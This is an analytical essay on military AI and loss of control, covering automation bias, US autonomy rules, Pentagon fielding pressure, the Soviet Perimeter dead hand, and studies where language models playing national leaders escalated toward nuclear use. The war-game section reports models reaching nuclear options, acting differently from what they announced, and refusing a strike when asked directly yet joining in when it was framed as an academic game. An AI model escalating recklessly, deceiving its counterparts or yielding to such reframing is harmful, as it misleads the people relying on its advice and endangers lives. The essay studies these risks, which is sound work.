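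Finally, staff officers have more information than they can read. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. US Central Command says American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in early 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire credits AI-assisted systems with helping them reach that pace. The pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and may have picked many of the targets before the war. But software that selects which reports reach the staff influences even the decisions that people still make themselves. Even if officers can reject its recommendations, they can't take account of a hospital if the software left out the report that mentioned it.

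### How approval turns into a formality

An army can give up human control of targeting without deciding to. Suppose an officer spends a ten-hour shift checking 100 attacks recommended by an AI system, with six minutes for each. Two of the recommendations are wrong, and the officer catches both. Because the system does so well, headquarters starts sending the officer 1,000 recommendations per shift. The system's error rate stays the same and a person must still approve every attack, but the officer now has only 36 seconds for each one. If the officer catches a quarter of the 20 errors, 15 mistaken attacks go ahead.

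These numbers are invented, but people do check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which participants did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. During the Iraq war in 2003, crews of the Patriot air defence system overestimated its ability to tell friend from foe, and it fired on friendly forces.

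Horowitz doesn't think such overconfidence has to last. He describes a life cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Armies have often been stuck in the second stage. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a survey almost a decade ago, soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have also found that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to overconfidence, so training could help. Horowitz thinks the most dangerous time is when armies are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious safety problems.

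An organisation can lengthen this period by rewarding use. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War orders its AI office to measure how much units use AI systems and how much the systems affect their missions, and says future funding will depend mainly on these measures. A unit that put a system aside whenever its officers had doubts would presumably score worse on use, even if the doubts were justified. Under the same strategy, a project called Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. "Decision support" implies that people still decide, but agents that help at every step would come closer to Skynet's broad authority than any drone does, especially if officers had stopped questioning them.

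### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a department summary, the weapons must also have proved reliable under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war and the applicable safety rules.

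The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it prohibits no particular weapon. A commander who sends autonomous drones into a marked area for an hour, with instructions to attack only tanks, has arguably exercised an appropriate level of judgment even though nobody approves the individual attacks. This would depend largely on how well the commander understood what the drones might mistake for a tank.

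The directive's exceptions matter more for a Skynet-style outcome. It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapons. This excludes the cyberattack agents that Dubber and Lazar warn about, and probably also a planning system whose advice officers always accept, because the system itself never fires anything. The strictest American rules on autonomy therefore cover individual weapons better than they cover the software that might direct them.

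The rules may also be getting looser. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department would do to limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. His questions reflect a critic's fears and don't establish what the new version contains.

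Congress, by contrast, has considered writing the requirement of human judgment into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. It would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgment, which would cover part of what the directive leaves out. But the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like in practice, so approval might still become a formality.

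The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies show a government pressing for fewer limits. In its January strategy, the Pentagon insists on models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The 2023 directive rules out no particular weapon, so those words could cover fully autonomous ones. A supplier that forbids such weapons in its own terms would have to drop that limit to sign. Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court after a dispute over fully autonomous weapons. However, a state might want such terms simply because it objects to a private company deciding what its army may do.

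Written rules also matter less if the people building the systems don't follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed one official from each project. Some of the projects automatically identify targets on the battlefield.

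- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and nothing in the survey links the gaps to competition with China. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, because if nobody watches how officers use the system, the department is unlikely to notice that approval has become a formality. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts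 by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### The drive to field autonomous systems sooner

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. He wants the command, led by a four-star commander, in place by 1 October 2027. According to the National Law Review, the office behind the project will recommend where to invest and will try out a way of buying equipment that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set a series of deadlines. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that they planned to propose a commander by early January for the president to nominate. It also reported doubts in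 Congress about the project. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may require new legislation.

A military command for autonomous warfare would not necessarily delegate more decisions to machines. It might set better standards, because one organisation would be responsible for systems now spread across the services. But it would also have a reason to want more autonomous systems, just as air forces want more aircraft.

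The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, said in an October letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they also wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the military buys in large numbers. People who doubt that militaries would let delegation to AI get out of control rely on this interest in weapons that work. But if combat is one of the tests, some systems will be used in war before anyone knows whether they pass.

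Two days before he launched Agincourt, Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that shows in more detail how a review process can make approval more likely. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue an interim approval and complete the paperwork later. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Any official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the task force in charge.

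Some of these changes are sensible. Having three services each repeat the same safety review does not make a soldier under drone attack safer. The memorandum also leaves the rules on using the weapons unchanged, and it counts a system as a success only if trained people can use it lawfully and safely. But officials must explain every refusal, which makes refusing more trouble than approving. The explanation is little trouble for an official who has found a clear fault, but more for one who only suspects that the tests missed something, which is most likely when failures are rare.

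### Why commanders might refuse

The best argument against widespread delegation is that soldiers have their own reasons to dislike machines they can't control. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive at the Pentagon, writes that "militaries want their systems to work", and a weapon with large safety flaws by definition does not work well. Commanders also want full control over their weapons, and political leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. The US military has been slow to put AI into critical systems partly because it is hard to prove that such systems are safe. Horowitz also points out that tired, angry and badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, so some automation could reduce errors.

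He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where an accident could do unbounded damage and the desire for control is strongest. The same reasoning gives less assurance that armies won't delegate decisions to cheap weapons. If a drone misses its target one time in five, an army may still want a thousand of them, because it loses one drone with each miss. Commanders would care more if the misses killed their own troops, and possibly less if they killed civilians on the other side. Wanting a weapon to work is therefore not quite the same as wanting it to be safe, and it would not protect an army from a treacherous turn.

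Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that armies could hand over their most important decisions even if they wanted to. He describes modern AI as automated prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information. A weather program can predict rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. People have to supply good data and judgment about what matters. Companies can usually supply both, because business takes place within laws, standards and shared expectations. Both are harder to supply in war, because the enemy hides and falsifies data, and commanders, politicians and allies disagree about the aims.

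Lindsay considers eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of past examples, clear feedback and no need for long reasoning from common sense. War meets few of these conditions. Commanders accept that bombs sometimes miss, so war does tolerate some error, but a hostage rescue does not. The thing to be learned must also not change quickly, and Lindsay notes that AI will undermine this condition if it speeds up war as its supporters expect.

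He finds an early version of this problem in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan started in the 1980s and the press called Star Wars. Its designers wanted computers to run the battle because people would be too slow. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the programme and published his objections. The software had to recognise missiles and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of the attack, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Engineers find and fix faults in most military software while it is in use in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. The same objection would apply to almost any AI system that had to take charge of a major war from the start.

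Parts of Lindsay's argument are out of date. He wrote in 2023 that AGI was still science fiction and based his case on narrow systems trained for one kind of prediction. Frontier models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning and can take on tasks for which nobody has collected specific training data. But an enemy can still feed them false information, and they can't settle what a war is for. An enemy might gain even more from deceiving weapons that keep learning in use. Most current systems are trained on fixed data before use, so testers can measure their weaknesses. Homeland Security News Wire warns that a weapon that kept learning in combat could change after testing, and that an enemy could use camouflage or electronic warfare to influence what it learned.

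Lindsay accepts that AI has military uses. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, are already in service, and he expects AI to spread in logistics, administration and intelligence, where armies have stable problems and established ways of handling them. He predicts that armed forces will adopt more formal procedures to accommodate automated systems, and that the result could become too complex to manage. This outcome is much less dramatic than Skynet, but staff who no longer understood their own procedures might struggle to notice when an automated part of them went wrong.

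### Weapons that armies field before they are ready

The sceptics show that handing major decisions to AI would often be a mistake, but armed forces have strong reasons to do it anyway. Parnas himself described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to change software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. The armed forces were fighting with software that still had faults, and they relied on people nearby to repair it. This works well enough when someone can notice a fault and has time to act, but it would work badly for a swarm that had lost its radio link.

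Some people also told Parnas they knew the Star Wars software could not be built but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. Lindsay thinks the same incentives exist today. Contractors and military services benefit directly from AI projects, while the risks fall on many other people, and few politicians can judge the technical claims. He adds that high expectations in the United States and China give both countries a competitive reason to invest. All of these people could support a system without believing it was safe.

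The drones reported in Ukraine fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. An army losing soldiers every day may reasonably prefer a weapon that works most of the time now to a reliable one in two years. An army at peace has less justification for this choice, but Hegseth has told his officials to approach trade-offs "as if we were at war". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. If officials follow his instruction, they will apply wartime standards to systems that nobody yet needs for a war.

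Horowitz expects caution mainly from soldiers, but they don't always decide whether to adopt AI. He suggests in a note that officers who are reluctant to adopt unproven technology could come into conflict with governments that expect wars to be fought at machine speed. In the United States, much of the recent pressure to adopt AI has come from civilian leaders. Officers who want reliable weapons they can control may still slow adoption by insisting on tests or by not using a system they have been given. This would be harder in an organisation that measures how often they use it.

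Autocratic governments have another reason to delegate, which has little to do with foreign rivals. Human pilots could turn their aircraft against the regime. Horowitz writes that robotic forces would let a small group of loyalists do the fighting from central command posts, and he thinks China may be particularly drawn to such centralisation. A ruler who fears his own officers would want obedient machines even more than an American general does. But he may also be more willing to replace those officers with a system that he believes is obedient, even though it might turn against him too.

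### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns the United States, China and Russia, but the strongest pressure to delegate decisions to AI may come from conflicts that aren't between great powers. In 2024, 61 conflicts involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) cite that figure in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* and ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states could make a loss of control more likely. They describe three ways this could happen.

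A government fighting for survival may rush a less safe AI system into use if making it safer would take time or reduce its performance. A long war can also leave a state with too few officials and officers to run its affairs. The state might then give AI systems their work in intelligence, coordination and command, along with access to sensitive information and the power to issue orders. It would be delegating broadly after losing many of the people who could supervise the systems.

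The remaining danger is that nobody could deal with a failure in time. In a war zone, outsiders may not see what an AI system is doing. If they notice a problem, they may not be able to tell whether an AI system, an enemy or a confused soldier caused it. Even if they can tell, there may be nobody with the legal authority, physical access or protection needed to shut the system down. AI systems built by different sides could also interact in untested ways and cause a failure even if each one worked as its owner intended.

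Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and say there is little direct evidence of how conflict affects the chance of losing control. They decline to estimate the risk because any number would look more precise than the evidence allows. All three dangers also require smaller states or armed groups to get hold of AI capable enough to be hard to control, perhaps through an ally or a model that anyone can download. Several of the effects could instead reduce the risk. A government at war may avoid unpredictable systems because it can't risk a disaster, satellite images may make war zones easier to observe, and AI could help a weak state keep better records and oversee its own forces. One of their main uncertainties is whether decision makers in a war put predictability ahead of capability. Horowitz expects they usually will, while Hegseth has told his department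 that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

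## Whether states would let AI decide on nuclear use

Commanders want to keep control over nuclear weapons more than over any others. Since the Cold War, though, the fear that an enemy might strike first and kill everyone with the authority to strike back has given states a reason to give up some of that control.

### Perimeter

The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or the "dead hand", is the nearest real counterpart to Skynet. According to *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020), Soviet leaders ordered it because they feared a "decapitating" American attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter made retaliation possible even after the leaders were dead, so an enemy had less reason to try such an attack.

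It worked in four steps:

1. The system detected a nuclear explosion.
2. It checked for signals from Moscow, and took silence to mean that a nuclear weapon had destroyed the capital.
3. It alerted nuclear launch officers.
4. The officers, who had authority to retaliate without further orders, could then launch the missiles.

The first three steps were automatic, and a human carried out the last. Soviet leaders had decided in advance to permit retaliation under these conditions, and the machine determined whether the conditions had been met. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* both makes that determination and fires. Perimeter's officers could at least refuse, although they might have had little evidence of their own that the alert was wrong.

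A system like this could make a crisis safer, because a leader who is sure the country could still retaliate after an attack has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. But silence doesn't reliably show that a government has been destroyed, since a nuclear accident during a communications failure might look much the same as an attack. Klare notes that Russian media claim Perimeter is still in service and uses some form of AI. Such claims deserve caution, since Russia benefits if its enemies believe them.

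### A false alarm in 1983

In September 1983, when relations between the superpowers were especially tense, the Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, doubted the report and waited. He then told his superiors he thought it was a computer error, and he was right. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence institution, the Soviet Oko satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile.

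Petrov's job was to report attacks, not to decide how to respond, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported this alarm as real. But he stopped a serious error before it reached anyone who could order a launch.

Klare's conclusion that machines are not capable of such doubts is too strong, because engineers can make a system wait until a second kind of sensor confirms an alarm. But they cannot easily prepare it for a mistake they have not thought of, whereas Petrov suspected that something was wrong without knowing about the clouds.

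### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need a similar system. They feared that "attack-time compression", the shrinking time between the first warning of an attack and its arrival, would leave a president too little time to respond. An intercontinental missile gives its target up to 30 minutes of warning. Some newer missiles can arrive within five, according to Klare, and may carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Lowther and McGiffin suggested an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the nuclear forces itself.

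This system would have delegated more to a machine than Perimeter did. People would have chosen the responses beforehand, but the system might have launched the missiles without an officer's approval. It also seems to have been intended to act while an attack was still under way, whereas Perimeter was designed to act only after detecting a nuclear explosion and then losing contact with commanders. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would therefore have been more dangerous with this system than with Perimeter.

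Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He described himself as one of the strongest supporters of military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. When asked whether the United States needed an automated launch system, he answered, "No. We do not." He thought the technology was immature and the decision too important to automate.

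Klare adds several technical objections. An enemy can hack an automated system or feed it false signals. Software may not be able to tell whether troops are moving to attack or to relieve other troops. There is also almost no real data to train it on, since the only nuclear weapons used in war are the two that the United States dropped on Japan. Simulations can replace that data only if they predict how leaders would behave in a real nuclear crisis, which nobody can check.

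The lack of time that Lowther and McGiffin identified is a real problem, but automation is among the riskier solutions, and there are less drastic ones. A state whose missile submarines can survive a first strike does not have to decide before the warheads land. It still needs someone alive to give the order, but it can name human successors or authorise officers in advance.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

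Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons use. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements. The factsheet does not include North Korea or Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

| State | Statement | What it covers |
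|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment, with oversight by the top leadership |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
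| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Response to a UN resolution on military AI | Support for the principle, and a call for every nuclear state to endorse it |
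| Israel, North Korea | None listed | – |

In the US-China statement, made at their meeting, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress also adopted this principle as US policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in 2026, even while loosening other limits on military AI.

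New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the subject of the 2024 statement "low-hanging fruit", since national leaders were never likely to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. That makes the promise more believable but less useful, because it rules out something that neither government seems to have wanted. It could still help if a future leader were tempted to hand the decision to AI, or if generals on one side needed reassurance about the other.

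The promises are also vague. According to the Arms Control Association, states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia has opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. Perimeter might satisfy most of the pledges, because it left the launch to people.

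The American, British and French wording is broader than the rest because it covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. Read strictly, it would require a person to control the intelligence summary that a president reads during an attack, but a looser reading would only require an officer to forward a summary written by AI.

### How advice could shape a launch

A president who orders a nuclear strike relies on a warning that an attack is coming, an assessment of who is behind it, and a list of possible responses. AI could help produce all three. Klare expects machines to do much of the work of judging an enemy's intentions and narrowing down the options, even if a person keeps the final authority.

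The assessment is especially important because it affects how likely a warning is to be real. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real, because false alarms are about a hundred times as common as attacks. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real.

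The same sensor readings can make an attack look unlikely or almost certain, depending on how likely one seemed beforehand. An AI system that misread a military exercise as preparation for war could therefore conclude from a false alarm that an attack was almost certain. Nobody knows how to set the starting probability of an attack accurately, because there has never been a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state.

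Conventional forces could introduce errors of this kind. The Pentagon has been building a system called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which gathers information from many sensors and sends summaries to units in combat. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that the system was "intertwined" with nuclear command and control, although some nuclear parts would have to stay separate. If the conventional system overestimated an enemy's hostility, it could pass the mistake on to the nuclear one.

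Leaders might also trust an AI system too much, and this automation bias would be harder to resist if they had only a few minutes to decide. A 2018 RAND study that Klare quotes predicted that commanders would treat an AI system's suggestions as equal to or better than those of human advisers. If several officers relied on the same summary, they would also seem to confirm each other when they were repeating one source.

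In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. A panel statement in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (July 2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Both views can be right, because a person who can stop an unauthorised launch might still approve one based on bad information.

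AI could also make warnings more accurate. Supporters of automation argue that it could sort through large amounts of data quickly and tell false alarms from real ones. A program that had correctly identified sunlight on clouds in 1983 would have spared Petrov the decision. The case for using AI is stronger when it checks for errors and gives people more time than when it recommends a strike.

### From flash crash to flash war

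Automated systems could also drive each other into a "flash war", a term inspired by the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. In that crash, some trading programs sold because prices were falling, which pushed prices down further, while others stopped buying.

Klare imagines a military version in which one country's computers misread an adversary's movements as preparation for an attack and order their own forces to get ready. The adversary's computers detect these preparations and respond in the same way, which seems to confirm the first reading. Each round makes both sides look more threatening, until one of them launches.

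The comparison helps explain how a feedback loop starts, but nuclear forces differ from stock trading in several ways. Trading programs were authorized to buy and sell, whereas no nuclear power says that its computers may launch missiles. A nuclear flash war would therefore require human decisions, unless a state had secretly automated them. Many military preparations are also much slower than stock trades, since a submarine still has to leave port even if a computer can order it to sea in a second.

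A nuclear flash war would be harder to start than the comparison with the 2010 flash crash suggests, but it would also be harder to stop. In 2010 a futures exchange in Chicago stopped trading for five seconds, which helped to break the spiral, and prices largely recovered within the hour. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Two hostile states have no common authority that can pause both armies, and nobody can undo a nuclear explosion.

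It is more plausible that AI would escalate a crisis into war while people still decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Automated cyberattacks or conventional weapons could cause this escalation in minutes, before leaders understood what had happened. Leaders would then have to make the nuclear decision during a war that none of them had chosen.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI might behave in such a crisis by having large language models play national leaders. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes these escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern. The models in the 2024 study are now several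 generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate experiment, which drew far more attention. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

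Many headlines reported that the models had used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. That figure is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one player reached the level that Payne labels "tactical use", so a game with a single strike counted as much as a game with a dozen. That level also includes two options that only threaten an all-out attack, so a game could in principle be counted because of a threat alone.

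Some of the confusion arises because another result was also 95 per cent, the share of games in which both players at least hinted at nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) put that result in its headline but quoted Payne on tactical use in the text. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* instead reported tactical use in about 75 per cent of games, possibly because Payne also gives the rate for each model, which was 86 per cent for Claude, 79 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.2. These rates average about 76 per cent, but they count each player separately, whereas a game counts if either player uses tactical nuclear weapons.

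All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening in three games. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told that the enemy was about to strike. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear option, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out attacks.

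*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents, 46 by its count across the 21 games, could only make things worse. Real accidents can also reduce the violence, as when a missile fails to launch. The criticism is fair for all-out war, but it can't explain most of the other results. For example, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions in any of the 21 games.

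### Why the models escalated

The game's rules explain some of this behaviour. A player that escalated further than its opponent usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game outright. Deaths did not count towards the result, nor did anything that would have happened after the last turn. Because the score was based mainly on territory, it did not reflect the risk that a real leader might win the disputed land and still lose the country.

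The wording of the scenarios mattered too. One told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another that "all options must be considered". Some scenarios also set a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so he cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. The difference is still a reason not to approve a model just because it behaved cautiously in one kind of test.

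Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that training data also contribute. Language models learn from published writing, and the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept a limited defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them, while officials often express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn from the threats and miss most of the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly yet.

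Models answer quite differently when the question changes. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with real countries in place of invented ones, and asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Actual use was rare, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which recommended it most often, did so in 1.9 per cent of answers. The same model was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

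These figures cannot be compared directly with the 95 per cent from Payne's study, because players in a game have many turns in which to cross the line at least once. With a constant 5 per cent chance per turn, for instance, a player would have about a 64 per cent chance of crossing it within 20 turns. Real players do not act independently from one turn to the next, but the calculation shows how a low rate per decision can become a high rate per game.

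The answers were also unstable. Models made the same choice in all five attempts at a crisis question only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models played a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, so the other side could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to discuss a strike when asked directly but took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

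### What the games say about real command

Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data on language models, not on the people who would fight a war. Human war games are valuable because the players bring their professional habits, fears and rivalries, and researchers can ask them afterwards why they acted that way. A model can also give reasons, but nobody can be sure that those reasons caused its choice.

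The games can't show how likely a state is to launch nuclear weapons. They leave out the advisers, officers and laws that stand between a recommendation and a launch, and no government has proposed giving a language model the authority to order one. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists, a use armed forces have already adopted.

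The experiments suggest that a staff asking a model for advice in a crisis might get a different answer if it asks again, translates the question or mentions a deadline. The staff could miss this if it asked only once. Asking several times and varying the wording would reveal some of this instability, but a nuclear crisis leaves little time for that.

The models were playing a role in a game that rewarded escalation, and aggressive play was one way to do what the researchers had asked. A model that recommends a nuclear strike under those conditions may be a terrible adviser, but the recommendation is not evidence that it defied its instructions.

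### Why people might start the war themselves

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that governments will never let AI decide on nuclear use, because leaders would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge, let alone start a nuclear war. It adds that proposing this could end a career in a democracy, and that dictators are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch.

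Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear attacks than in conventional ones. Conventional forces need help finding small, moving targets, but most nuclear targets are large, and planners choose them in advance. According to the same commentary, a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found no project for nuclear decisions. This is good evidence about ordinary procurement, but a government would be unlikely to publicize a secret system for automatic nuclear retaliation.

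The Soviet Perimeter system counts against the claim that leaders will never delegate. Soviet leaders kept their power while they lived, but they let a machine help decide whether to retaliate if they were killed. A dictator can want complete control and still build an automatic response to his assassination. The commentary is more convincing about a leader who is alive and in command than about a system that takes over when the leader can't be reached.

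The paper's more important argument is that AI can make nuclear war more likely even without launch authority. One reason is arms racing. In earlier races, a country could be well behind and still feel fairly safe. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, yet it fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, although the United States has about 3,700. But if leaders believe that a small lead in AI could become permanent, they may see any gap as an emergency.

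Miscalculation adds to the danger because a rival's AI is hard to measure. Governments have misjudged even weapons they could count. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and according to AI Frontiers, these errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI also makes deception easier, and US and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to fake images online.

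Machine speed leaves less time to correct such mistakes. Hypersonic glide weapons can manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later than intercontinental missiles, although the weapons are not much faster. This could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of the most dangerous American proposals came early, and President Kennedy's advisers had days to discard them.

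This last point makes the commentary's conclusion somewhat less certain. If leaders have too little time to decide, Lowther and McGiffin's argument for automation becomes more tempting. Longer warning times and forces that can survive an attack would give leaders less reason to rush or to delegate the decision.

Suppose that a president does make the mistake. An AI-assisted assessment wrongly indicates that a rival is about to attack, the president orders a strike, and millions of people die in the exchange that follows. Rivalry and haste contributed, and officials may have delegated too much of the assessment, but the president could have refused to launch. Better alignment would not necessarily have helped, because a system that follows its instructions perfectly can still give wrong information. This would be a catastrophe, and the harm would be permanent, but it would not be a Skynet-style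 loss of control because people would still control the AI.

A dead hand's design could bring it closer to Skynet. To deter an enemy, it has to keep working after losing contact with the leadership, and the enemy must not be able to switch it off with a forged order. Engineers would therefore have good reasons to make it hard to stop. If its owners then lost their codes or communications, they might be unable to stop it either, even though it had never pursued a goal of its own.

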